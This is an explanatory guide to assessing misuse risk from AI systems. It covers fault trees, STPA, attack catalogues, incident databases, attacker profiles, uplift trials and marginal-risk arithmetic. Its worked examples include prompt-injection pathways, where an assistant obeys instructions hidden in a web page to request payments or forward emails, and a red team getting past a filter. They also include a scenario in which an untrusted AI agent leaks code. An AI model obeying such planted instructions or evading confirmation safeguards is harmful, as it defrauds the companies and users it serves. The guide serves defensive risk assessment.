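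The number of combinations grows quickly. Ten aspect groups make 45 pairs, but 61 aspects make 1,830, which would take about 150 hours to assess at five minutes each. There are 35,990 ways to choose three aspects, and some of these combinations are dangerous. For example, strong logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system could together let the AI plan a sophisticated attack. For combinations of three, Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to collect known and imagined threats instead of working through every combination.

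A misuse assessor can also save time on the pairs by starting from the pathways already on the list and asking which other aspect would remove the misuser's biggest obstacle. For instance, the programmer with the invented package profits only if many people see the name he registered. The aspect that matters to him is Speed & Scale, because the assistant handles so many package requests. Pairing his pathway with Moral Reasoning would probably add nothing.

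### Making variants with propagation operators

An assessor can use the propagation operators to turn one pathway into several. The assessor applies an operator to one step of a finished pathway and checks whether a different harm results. If it does, the assessor logs the variant as a separate scenario with its own severity and likelihood.

Four of the 26 operators are particularly useful for misuse. The invented package illustrates each of them.

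- *Accumulation* means that small harms add up over time to a major one. Instead of stealing passwords, the package could quietly use each computer to earn cryptocurrency for the programmer. Each victim loses a few dollars' worth of electricity, and few of them complain, but over several years the total becomes large.
- *Correlation* means that harm emerges when many users or copies of a system make the same decision, even though tests of single answers do not reveal it. If the assistant gives the same invented name to everyone who asks a certain question, thousands of programmers could install the package in the same week. A tester who checked answers one at a time would see only an occasional mistake.
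- *Accrual* means that a serious event with a low probability in the short term becomes fairly likely over a longer period. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that a hospital installs the package.
- *Adversarial exploitation* is the use of crafted inputs. The programmer could stop waiting for errors and try thousands of questions to find the ones that most reliably produce invented names. He could then publish a tutorial that encourages people to ask them.

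The arithmetic for accrual is simple if the months are independent. With a probability *p* each month, the probability of at least one event in *n* months is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the hospital, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. An assessor who looked only at the first month, when the chance is 1%, might dismiss the pathway.

Adversarial exploitation changes both the harm and the kind of misuse. A programmer who exploits an error they happen to notice is an opportunist, but one who searches for errors systematically is planning an attack. The assessor should keep both variants in the list because they may need different safeguards.

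Wisakanto and colleagues describe the accrual operator inconsistently. In an example about biased medical diagnoses, they explain it as small harms adding up to a large one, which is how they define accumulation in Appendix C. An assessor should follow the appendix, because estimating accumulation requires the size of each small harm and the number of victims, whereas estimating accrual requires a probability and a length of time.

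In another of the framework's examples, careless developers misuse a system that writes code, and self-replicating scripts then exploit the resulting vulnerabilities. The same weaknesses spread across critical infrastructure while the police cannot see how people are using the system. Coordinated attacks follow, and the economy suffers. This chain is of interest to misuse assessors because it begins with people who mean no harm, and malicious people enter only later. It also includes a step called "automated exploitation", which is not among the 26 operators, so the list seems to work better as a set of prompts than as a strict vocabulary.

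Applying every operator to all six pathways would mean 156 attempts, many of which would make no sense. A stolen address, for example, has no obvious environmental effect. An assessor can concentrate on variants that would change the severity, the likelihood or the choice of safeguard.

### Choosing how deep to go

Assessors choose the depth of the scan before they begin. The framework has eleven protocols, called assessment maturity levels (AMLs), with codes from AML-008 to AML-221. AML-008 is the shallowest and covers a restricted range. In the other codes, each digit corresponds to a choice:

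| Digit | Value | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Assesses each aspect group as a whole |
| First | 1 | Assesses each group, while considering the aspects inside it |
| First | 2 | Assesses each aspect separately |
| Second | 1 | Leaves out combinations of aspects |
| Second | 2 | Includes combinations of aspects |
| Third | 0 | Leaves out the propagation operators |
| Third | 1 | Includes the propagation operators |

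Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 for standard assessments. It covers combinations of aspects but leaves out the operators, which is a drawback when assessing misuse because the operators include targeted misuse, untargeted misuse and adversarial exploitation. An assessor following the standard protocol therefore does not have to go through the part of the framework that names them. AML-121 adds the operators and is probably the better choice for misuse if the assessor has time.

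An assessor who treats Operational Affordance as a single item might write one scenario about stolen passwords, consider the group finished, and miss the hidden instruction on the price list, which belongs to a different aspect of the same group. Going through the aspects separately makes such omissions less likely, but covering 61 aspects takes far longer than covering ten groups. The PRA for AI project acknowledges that a thorough assessment may be too demanding for small organisations or products that change quickly.

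### When to stop

The framework does not set a number of pathways for each aspect. Wisakanto and colleagues say the right number depends on the aspect, the context and the information available. They require assessors to record why they stopped listing pathways for one aspect before they move on to the next, and advise them to start with the pathways that look most severe.

Starting with the most severe harms makes sense when time is short, but it could lead assessors to neglect opportunistic abuse. Disclosing the landlord's address harms one person, which looks trivial next to an attack on a power grid. But anyone who happens to find the same weakness can exploit it, so the total harm might be considerable. A misuse assessor can guard against this neglect by requiring at least one competence pathway and one limitation pathway for every aspect, or a written explanation if either is missing.

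After that minimum, the assessor can reasonably stop when new pathways differ from old ones only in their details. If a jealous colleague replaces the tenant and a rival replaces the landlord, the assessor can record both versions as one pathway, because the assistant still gives out an address to somebody who lied about being family, and the same safeguard would stop it. A pathway in which the assistant finds the address in a leaked document is worth adding, because a better check on who is asking would not help if the document is already public.

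### Anchoring on the supplied examples

The PRA for AI project warns that its categories and examples might anchor assessors, keeping their thinking close to whatever they saw first. An assessor who starts from Appendix F will probably list many clever scams and honest mistakes, but few cases of people who find a weakness by chance and use it.

Assessors can reduce the effect by writing their own pathways for an aspect before they look at the examples. In a team, each member should do this alone. Wisakanto and colleagues ask team members to estimate risks independently and then discuss large disagreements, and the same procedure would work for listing pathways. A pathway that only one member thought of deserves particular attention, since the others may all have missed it for the same reason.

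The team can then compare its list with an outside collection. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest the AI Risk Repository, among other sources. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. Because the database combines so many sources, it is less likely to have the same gaps as any one list, though it could still lack a risk that everyone has overlooked. The team should consult it only after writing its own pathways, because it too can anchor people.

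## Listing pathways from harms, known attacks and past incidents

An assessor who scans a system's properties can still miss a pathway, often because nobody considered who might misuse the system or who might be harmed. The assessor can find some of these pathways by starting outside the system, with a harm, a method that attackers already use, the safeguards around the system, or past incidents.

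### Working back from a payment fraud

Searching backward from a harm helps an assessor check whether the forward search was complete. In one example from Wisakanto and colleagues, the harm is the manipulation of a whole society. To cause it, a system would have to model people's psychology well, which would require sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour.

A fault tree makes this kind of search more systematic. Suppose an assessor starts with a company that pays money it does not owe, and works out how the illustrative assistant could contribute:

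- The company pays money it does not owe. (OR: either branch is enough.)
  - A fraudster's request succeeds. (AND: all three are necessary.)
    - A convincing request reaches the finance director. (OR)
      - The assistant researches the managing director for the fraudster and imitates his style.
      - The managing director's own assistant obeys an instruction hidden in a web page and emails the request from his account.
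    - Nobody confirms the request by phone.
    - The fraudster has a bank account that can receive the money.
  - A real supplier collects twice on one invoice. (AND: all three are necessary.)
    - The assistant drafts an approval for an invoice that the company has already paid.
    - The supplier notices the mistake and starts sending reminders for paid invoices on purpose.
    - A clerk approves the draft without checking the accounts.

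Engineers call the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm minimal cut sets. To find them, the assessor replaces each OR gate with its alternatives:

(imitation OR hidden instruction) AND no phone call AND account
= (imitation AND no phone call AND account) OR (hidden instruction AND no phone call AND account)

With the supplier's branch, that makes three cut sets.

| Route | What the assistant contributes | What else has to happen |
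|---|---|---|
| Imitated manager | Competences in research and writing | No phone call; a bank account |
| Hidden instruction | A limitation: it obeys text on web pages | An attacker alters a page that the manager's assistant will read; no phone call; a bank account |
| Double payment | A limitation: it loses track of which invoices the company has paid | The supplier notices and exploits it; the clerk does not check |

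A phone call to the managing director would stop the first two routes in the table, even though they rely on different properties of the assistant. It would not prevent the double payment, because the supplier is real and would confirm the invoice.

The double payment is also the easiest route to overlook, because someone analysing "payment fraud" tends to picture a fraudster with a plan, and the supplier had no plan until the company paid him twice. An assessor can correct for this by asking, at each OR gate, whether somebody could get the same result without having planned it.

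Backward search finds only routes to harms that somebody has already thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that fault trees of known component failures can be insufficient for AI, because a system can fail in ways the trees don't include.

### Adapting a catalogue of attacks

MITRE ATT&CK groups hackers' methods by tactic, which is what the intruder wants to achieve at one stage, and then by technique, which is how. Phishing, the entry that Wisakanto and colleagues adapt, is a technique under the tactic Initial Access. An assessor could turn it into a pathway in four steps:

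1. Note where the technique comes in an attack. Phishing gets an intruder into a network, so it is an early step in a pathway and not a harm in itself.
2. Work out which part of the job an AI system could do. It could research one employee and write a message designed to convince her in particular, which is known as spear phishing.
3. File the result under an aspect, in this case Psychology and Cognitive Science, presumably because the AI contributes persuasion more than hacking skill.
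4. Add the person at the start and the harm at the end.

For the illustrative assistant, the finished pathway might begin with a gang that wants a company's payroll records. The assistant learns that an employee has just spoken at a conference and writes to her posing as the organiser, with a link to "her photographs". She enters her password on a fake page, and the gang uses it to copy her colleagues' bank details. Modellers can use later tactics in the catalogue, such as Exfiltration, to work out how the pathway continues.

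The catalogue is useful because its techniques are realistic, but it covers only what intruders do to computer networks. An assessor using it would not think of the tenant who wants to frighten his landlord. It may also lack attacks that used to take too much labour, such as writing a separate threat to each of a clinic's thousands of patients. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest adding catalogues from fields such as finance and biosecurity. Lists of failures in AI agents help identify limitations, and the example of the poisoned document came from one.

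### Developers' threat scenarios

Some AI developers also work backward from very large harms. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that only Meta and xAI gave concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. xAI broke the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps.

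Meta wrote that it used "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios pertaining to each of our catastrophic outcomes". It then listed the capabilities that would make each scenario possible. One outcome is a fully automated break-in at a company that follows the best current security practices. In the scenario, an AI system gets into the network, moves from machine to machine and steals trade secrets or holds the company to ransom, for far less than the black-market price of such an attack. The enabling capability is solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional, which Meta can test for before anyone attempts the attack.

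Another of Meta's outcomes was widespread economic damage from long-form fraud and scams. This is the closest match to the payment fraud above, though on a much larger scale.

Meta announced a new version of its framework in April 2026, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still goes from outcomes to scenarios to capabilities. For scenarios with human attackers, Meta considers both governments and other groups, and separates high-skill from low-skill actors. It holds workshops with experts, including government officials for some risks, and designs new tests when they identify new scenarios.

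The new version also changes how much a model must contribute to a scenario. Stelling and colleagues report that Meta had previously committed to stop developing models that would "uniquely enable" a scenario. The new thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one, and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* defines "high risk" in those terms. This should make it harder to dismiss a pathway just because criminals could follow it with other tools.

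The other large developers published less detail. In the documents that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI mentioned using threat modelling to decide whether safeguards were sufficient, but said little about how. Google DeepMind used threat models to justify its security levels. For example, it reasoned that someone who stole an advanced model could use it to develop more powerful ones.

Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models, but it has since rewritten its policy. The trade article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* says the company's new reports describe threat scenarios, capabilities and mitigations, and come out every three to six months. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July keeps these reports. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold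 for novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat model more closely. Assessors who borrow a developer's scenarios should therefore check which version they have.

These scenarios are of limited use for modelling everyday misuse. The companies wrote them for catastrophes, so they exclude harms such as a leaked home address. The scenarios also list the capabilities that would enable an attack but omit the limitations that would help enable it. An assessor of the illustrative assistant could keep the method but choose a smaller outcome, such as a firm losing a month's payroll, and add a column for the limitations an attacker would need.

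### Looking for gaps in the safeguards

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that engineers use in aviation, railways and car-making. They treat harm as the result of inadequate control, so they look at how people and machines keep a process within safe limits. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains how to apply it to advanced AI. The analysis has four stages:

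1. Name the losses to avoid, and the hazards that would lead to them under the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands control, and what feedback comes back. Controllers can be people, teams, computer programs or AI agents.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that would lead to a hazard in some situation.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen.

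At stage 3, the analyst checks every command in the same four ways. Suppose the illustrative assistant must ask its user to confirm before sending an email based on something it read on a web page.

| Check | How the confirmation could be unsafe | What a misuser could do |
|---|---|---|
| The command is missing | The assistant mistakes text on the page for its user's own request, so it does not ask | Hide an instruction in the page |
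| The command itself causes a hazard | The assistant asks about a "reply to supplier" without mentioning the attached files | Have confidential files attached to a routine reply |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant asks after sending the email | Get the data before the user can refuse |
| The duration is wrong | One "yes" covers every email for the rest of the day | Wait for a harmless approval, then trigger a harmful email |

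At stage 4, the analyst might realise that users approve everything because the assistant asks them thirty times a day. No part of the system has broken, so a search for faulty parts would probably miss the problem. Mylius considers STPA's ability to find dangers in systems that work exactly as designed one of its main advantages.

Mylius tested STPA on a published scenario in which an untrusted AI agent could leak a company's code, and found technical, human, organisational and operational causes. This shows that STPA can uncover a wide range of causes, though Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same ones.

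STPA takes time and inside knowledge. The analyst needs an accurate map of the safeguards, which an outside assessor may not be able to get. Mylius argues that the effort can still be modest. In a Google pilot, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, so it provides little evidence of how well STPA finds misuse.

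As with the scan of the system's properties, the assessor has to add the misuser. STPA is also less helpful when misuse looks like ordinary use. If a fraudster asks for a polite email about an overdue invoice, every safeguard may work as intended and still let the request through because nothing in it indicates fraud.

### Learning from incident collections

Past incidents show what people have done, so they are a good check on the pathways an assessor imagines. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) studied 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases. They recorded who was harmed, what the harm was, and every failure that contributed to it. Two researchers practised on a tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

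Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, about 40% of the total. Much of it involved deepfakes, including impersonations of executives to defraud their companies and non-consensual sexual images. By contrast, the researchers recorded a lack of robustness against adversarial prompts 19 times and a failure of safety guardrails 13 times. This fits Marchal and colleagues' finding that most reported misuse exploits what a system does well.

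Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system. An assessor who asks only the illustrative assistant's customers about problems would therefore miss many victims, such as a finance director who has never used it.

The low counts for adversarial prompts and failed guardrails are not good evidence that these weaknesses are rare. Li and colleagues share Marchal and colleagues' concerns about sensational reporting and company secrecy. The databases also define an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up slowly. A package that takes a few dollars' worth of electricity from each victim might never appear in them.

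Other collections of incidents can show a different pattern. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most of the harm was not malicious. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. That is plausible, but the cited analysis used language models to classify its cases, which may explain part of the contrast.

Li and colleagues' category of malicious use also does not separate planned attacks from impulsive ones, so an assessor has to check the original reports to see whether someone prepared for months or acted on impulse while trying out a new tool.

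The MIT AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues describe, is broader, but its entries are risks that people have written about, some of which have never happened. It classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release. Someone assessing misuse can start with risks that humans cause intentionally after release, but this filter would hide accidental failures that somebody could exploit.

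Version 4 of the database added nine sources, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). They include Li and colleagues' study and a MITRE report based on 135 incidents with chatbots. The database probably has more entries than there are distinct risks, since different sources often describe the same risk.

### Red-team findings and machine-generated ideas

Red teams attack a system to see what goes wrong. Their findings usually give an assessor the middle of a pathway. For example, testers might show that the illustrative assistant reveals an address to anyone who claims to be a relative. The assessor still has to work out who would tell that lie and what they would do with the address.

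Testers often can't tell whether they have drawn out everything a system can do, so a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the system is safe. Wisakanto and colleagues add that red teams don't cover the range of threats systematically, and that their results often stay separate from other assessments. Among the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found none that committed to using red-team findings in its risk models. Meta's newer framework comes closer, because its final risk analysis is usually a threat-modelling exercise that draws on test results and on reported incidents with other models.

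Assessors can also have a language model suggest pathways for people to sort through. Mylius expects language models to do better when the analyst breaks the work into small, well-defined tasks. An open request for "ways to misuse this assistant" will probably produce familiar scams. It may be more useful to ask for ten ways a confirmation could come too late, or ten people who might profit from a duplicate payment.

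The person screening these ideas should check that the system really has the property, that someone has a reason and the means to exploit it, and that each step leads to the next. Mylius cites a 2025 review which concluded that using language models to write safety arguments should be considered experimental until further research proves it valid. The same caution seems sensible here, particularly because a fluently written scenario can hide an impossible step.

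### Merging the lists

The assessor now has several overlapping lists. To combine them, the assessor can write every pathway in the same form, giving its actor, competence or limitation, steps and harm, and the search that produced it. As in the scan, two pathways can share an entry if they differ only in detail and the same safeguards would stop both.

The imitated manager from the fault tree, for instance, is the same pathway as the false invoice from the scan of the assistant's properties. The incidents with fake executives that Li and colleagues report also support this pathway, so the assessor can record all three sources in one entry. The spear-phishing pathway stays separate because a phone call before each payment would not protect the payroll records.

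Some pathways share a step but are not duplicates. In the pathway from the scan, an attacker uses a hidden instruction to have a firm's emails forwarded to him. In the one from the fault tree, an attacker uses it to request a payment. Both belong on the list because the harms differ, but the assessor should mark the limitation they share, since both become less likely if the developer fixes it.

The sources often overlap, so a pathway that turned up in four searches is not necessarily more likely than one that turned up in a single search. Li and colleagues and Hoffmann both used the AI Incident Database, and the MIT repository now includes Li and colleagues' results. One well-publicised fraud could therefore appear in all three.

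### Which searches favour which kind of misuse

None of these studies compared all the methods on the same system, so the table below is a judgement based on where each search starts.

| Search | Good for finding | Likely to miss | Kind of misuse it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Combinations of events behind a known harm | Harms nobody listed | Targeted attacks |
| Attack catalogue | Steps that intruders already use | Misuse outside computer networks | Targeted attacks |
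| Developers' threat scenarios | Catastrophic attacks | Small, frequent harms | Targeted attacks that use competences |
| STPA | Gaps in and between safeguards | Misuse that looks like ordinary use | Either kind, mostly exploiting limitations |
| Incident collections | Misuse that became public | Covert or gradual harm | Either kind, mostly using competences |
| Red teaming | Weaknesses that testers can demonstrate | Weaknesses they failed to trigger | Either kind, mostly exploiting limitations |
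| Language-model ideas | Variations on known misuse | Misuse that few people have described | Depends on the request |

The searches that favour targeted attacks all start from something an attacker wants, which works poorly for opportunists. An assessor is more likely to find opportunists' pathways by starting with a weakness, as in STPA or red teaming, and then asking who might come across it in ordinary use.

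Even then, a professional tester is a poor substitute for a bored customer, so the assessor could also read complaints, refund records and public forums, where people often boast about tricks they have found. For the illustrative assistant, the assessor might find the supplier's pathway sooner from a post titled "it paid my invoice twice" than from any of the searches in the table.

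## Modelling a targeted attack that uses what the system does well

People who plan an attack have usually chosen their goal before they open an AI system, and they could often pursue it without one. To model this kind of misuse, an assessor has to work out how much the system adds. There are five steps:

1. Describe the attacker's skill, money, time and aim.
2. Divide the attack into stages.
3. Find the stage that stops this attacker today.
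4. Estimate how much the system would help.
5. Subtract the harm that the attacker would have done anyway.

The help in step 4 is the uplift, or how much better a person performs a harmful task with the system than without it. The marginal risk is what remains after step 5. An example is the false invoice pathway from the scan of the illustrative assistant, in which a gang uses the assistant to imitate a managing director so that the finance director pays a bill the company doesn't owe.

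### Describing the attacker

How much an AI system's ability helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A system that explains laboratory methods clearly could save a novice months of study but would teach a professor little. Yet many developers leave the attacker vague. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "well-resourced". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Magic, which develops coding models, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million of computing on an attack on critical infrastructure.

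Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. The last column of the table describes the invoice gang this way, using invented details.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The invoice gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Types prompts into an ordinary interface | Does things with AI that experts thought impossible | Tier 1 of 5: ordinary prompts |
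| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery of the field | Tier 3 of 5: knows how companies approve invoices |
| Organizational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people | Tier 2 of 5: five people with an informal leader |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities | Tier 1 of 4: laptops and phones |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Tier 2 of 5: $20,000 |
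| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Tier 4 of 5: three months |

Zhang designed the taxonomy for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the tiers fit fraud less closely. The money boundaries, for example, draw on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time boundaries draw on how long terrorists spent planning and how long hackers stayed in a network undetected, which Zhang concedes are different phases of an attack.

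The six attributes do not include the attacker's aim. Zhang says that the small criminal group in one example wants quick money, but the group's profile code leaves this out. An assessor of misuse should add the aim, because it affects what the attacker does after a setback. A gang that only wants money will probably abandon a wary company for an easier target, whereas a former employee who wants to ruin that company will keep trying.

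The tiers are also harder to apply than they look. Zhang codes the criminal group as "Advanced" in technical sophistication, but its fluency with AI is described as "intermediate", which is the name of the tier below. The group also rents its infrastructure but has the code for attackers who own theirs. So two assessors should code each profile separately and compare their answers.

The six attributes allow 12,500 profiles, so an assessor has to choose a few that matter. Zhang permits ranges, such as any attacker with up to a month, which helps when nobody knows exactly who might attack.

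The profile also determines how to test the system. Zhang cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs more. A low-budget test could therefore underestimate what a rich attacker could do. For the invoice gang, a cheap test with ordinary prompts would be realistic.

### Finding the stage that stops the attacker

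*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) divides cyberattacks into stages using the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, led the research. The paper's model includes a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack, so the attacker must succeed at every one. This simplifies the arithmetic but ignores partial success, such as when a thief copies half the files before somebody notices.

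By the same rule, the false invoice has four stages. The figures are illustrative, and each is the gang's chance of completing a stage after completing the previous ones. The right-hand column assumes that the assistant's safeguards have already failed.

| Stage | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who approves payments, and how | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Write messages that convince the finance director | 0.08 | 0.5 |
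| Receive at least $10 million before anyone phones to check | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Move the money before the bank can recall it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All four stages | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Today the gang's attempts fail mostly because of the writing. None of its members can keep up a managing director's tone for weeks, and the finance director notices. The assistant is good at this, so it multiplies the gang's chance of success by ten.

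When the gang uses the assistant, the hardest stage is getting such a large payment through before anyone phones to check. A better writing assistant would now help less. Even if it made the first two stages certain to succeed, the gang's overall chance of success would rise only to 0.05, because the company and the bank would still stop most attempts. An assessor who looked only at the quality of the messages would miss this limit.

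When a stage offers several methods, Murray and colleagues distinguish cases in which the attacker can try them all from cases in which he can try only one. Suppose an email has a 0.5 chance of convincing the finance director and a phone call has a 0.3 chance. If the gang could try both, and the results were independent, its chance of convincing her would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.65. But a failed email would probably make her suspicious, so it is more realistic to assume that the gang gets only one try, with a chance of 0.5 by email or 0.3 by phone.

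The team also advises against dividing an attack too finely. If nobody knows how a state's hackers would get into a network, separate guesses for six possible methods only add speculation.

### The three-factor formula

Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for the probability of a whole scenario:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

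The last factor is the probability of harm once somebody has misused the capability, which is usually much higher than the overall probability of harm. All three factors apply to the assessment period, such as one year.

The formula has no separate factor for safeguards, although an attempt that the system refuses does not produce the harm. An assessor can divide the middle factor in two:

P(capability misused | exists) = P(attempt | exists) × P(safeguards fail | attempt)

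Separating the two parts is useful because the chance of an attempt depends mostly on criminals, while the chance that the safeguards fail depends largely on the developer.

### Evidence for each factor

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the investigation of a possible misuse into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use. The last column of the table shows where each stage seems to fit in the formula, which the paper does not use.

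| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | Factor it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system be used for this at all? | Red teaming, probing by other AI models | Capability exists |
| Performance | How well does it work? | Benchmarks, experiments, estimates of its added value to criminals | Harm, given misuse |
| Observed use | Do people use it this way? | Developers' monitoring, journalism, incident databases | Misuse, given the capability |

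A single success in testing is enough to show that an attack is plausible, but a failure is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a slightly different prompt might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which a model did better when the prompt began by telling it to take a deep breath. Testers can get stronger evidence by training the model to do the harmful task. If it still fails, it probably couldn't do the task without that training. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin, which means counting a system as capable if it comes close enough that later improvements could close the gap.

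How people use a system is the best evidence of what they want to do with it, but before release an assessor has to rely on how people misused earlier systems.

In an example from Wisakanto and colleagues, an assessor wants to know how likely a misuser is to get round a system's safety guidelines, and a red team has got past one filter 30% of the time. The assessor should consider the test conditions, results from comparable cases, the rest of the system and how relevant the result is to this pathway. The assessor then records the 30% as "partial evidence" for that step of the pathway, alongside whatever else they know.

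The right estimate could be well above or below 0.3. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting through at least once. But professional testers may be much more skilled than the attacker in the profile, and the system may have other safeguards behind the filter, both of which would lower the estimate. The assessor needs to know whether the 30% refers to single prompts or to testers who each had a week, which the example doesn't specify.

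### The invoice fraud in numbers

For the illustrative assistant, the capability plainly exists, because anyone can watch it write a fluent email. Its probability is 1. The assessor puts the chance that the gang attempts the fraud within a year at 0.5. The safeguards fail with a probability of 0.3, which covers the whole attempt, including any retries before the developer closes the gang's account. If they fail, the table of stages gives a 0.02 chance that the company loses at least $10 million. The calculation is:

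1 × (0.5 × 0.3) × 0.02 = 0.003

That is three chances in a thousand each year. Without the assistant, the same gang would still make the attempt half the time, and succeed with a probability of 0.002:

0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001

The marginal risk is the difference, 0.003 − 0.001 = 0.002. This assumes that a gang stopped by the safeguards gives up instead of returning to its old methods.

Subtraction makes the marginal risk sensitive to errors. If the safeguards fail half as often as the assessor thinks, the risk with the assistant falls by half, to 0.0015, but the marginal risk falls by three-quarters, to 0.0005. An assessor should therefore report the risk with the assistant, the risk without it, and the difference.

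The factors may also depend on each other, as Wisakanto and colleagues warn. Suppose one gang in five is skilled. Skilled gangs get past the safeguards 90% of the time and then steal the money 6% of the time, while the figures for the others are 15% and 1%. The averages across all gangs are still 0.3 and 0.02, and multiplying them gives 0.006. But the true chance that a gang both gets past the safeguards and steals the money is twice as high:

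0.2 × 0.9 × 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.012

The gangs that get past the safeguards are mostly the ones that are good at the rest of the fraud, so the 0.02 in the main calculation must be the figure for gangs that have already got past the safeguards, not for gangs in general.

The marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. The 0.001 assumes the gang has no AI at all. If the gang could use a rival assistant and reach a risk of 0.0025, the marginal risk of this one would be only 0.0005. Either baseline can be right, depending on the question. A developer deciding whether to release one more assistant may want to compare it with the tools already available. But if every developer does this, each can truthfully report a small addition while fraud as a whole becomes much more common. Zhang points out that two organisations can seem to measure the same risk while using different baselines,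 so an assessor should always state which baseline a figure uses.

### Measuring uplift

The figures for the first two stages of the fraud are guesses, but researchers have three main ways to replace such guesses with measurements.

Automated tests are the cheapest method. Researchers give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers. LAB-Bench, for example, contains more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biological research. Anyone with access to such a test can repeat it on a new model, which makes it useful for tracking progress. But the test doesn't involve a person who misunderstands an answer, asks again and tries something else, so a high score shows what the model knows, not how much a criminal would gain from using it.

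In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker, adapt as they go, and can judge whether the system's advice would work in practice. Zhang reports that experts who tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on biology concluded that it could speed up research but not produce truly new insights. Such results depend heavily on who the testers are and what resources they have. An expert may also fill gaps in an answer without noticing, where a novice would get stuck.

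An uplift trial directly measures the difference that access to an AI system makes. Researchers randomly give some participants access and compare them with a group that does not have it. The participants need to resemble the attacker in the profile, because researchers can learn little about professional criminals from a trial with students.

For the invoice gang, an automated test could score how closely the assistant matches a sample of someone's writing. Former fraud investigators could try the whole scheme on a company that had agreed to take part. An uplift trial would work better for a single stage than for the whole fraud. With a success rate of 0.002, a control group of 500 people would produce one success on average, too few for a useful comparison. A trial of the writing stage, where the assessor expects the success rate to rise from 0.08 to 0.5, would need far fewer participants.

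Two trials from 2026 show how much the choice of task matters. In one, C. B. C. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who had access to several leading AI models with novices who had only internet search. The AI group was about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of biology procedures in a real laboratory, either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% (about four people) completed the series, against 6.6% (about five people) in the internet group. This difference is too small to show that AI made anyone perform worse, and the AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks.

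The trial had so few successes that it couldn't rule out a substantial effect on completing the series. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to about 6 points better, which would nearly double the internet group's rate. Still, an effect as large as the one in the knowledge trial looks unlikely. This is probably because novices in a laboratory are held back by small mistakes and a lack of manual practice, which a written answer does little to correct. The models helped most with a stage of the attack that was not the main obstacle.

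Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that high scores on knowledge tests can exaggerate practical uplift, and this could well remain true of newer models. It is weaker evidence of how much newer models help, because a model better at spotting what went wrong in an experiment might remove the obstacle that stopped most participants, and people are also getting better at using AI. No comparable laboratory trial of models released in 2026 seems to have been published.

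The trial is also weak evidence about skilled attackers. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. People in such a programme already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so an assessor would need a different trial for them.

### When the system carries out the attack

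Uplift means the AI system helps a person perform a task better. In an autonomous attack, the system carries out many of the steps itself, and the person mainly chooses the target and checks the results. Most real cases probably fall between the two.

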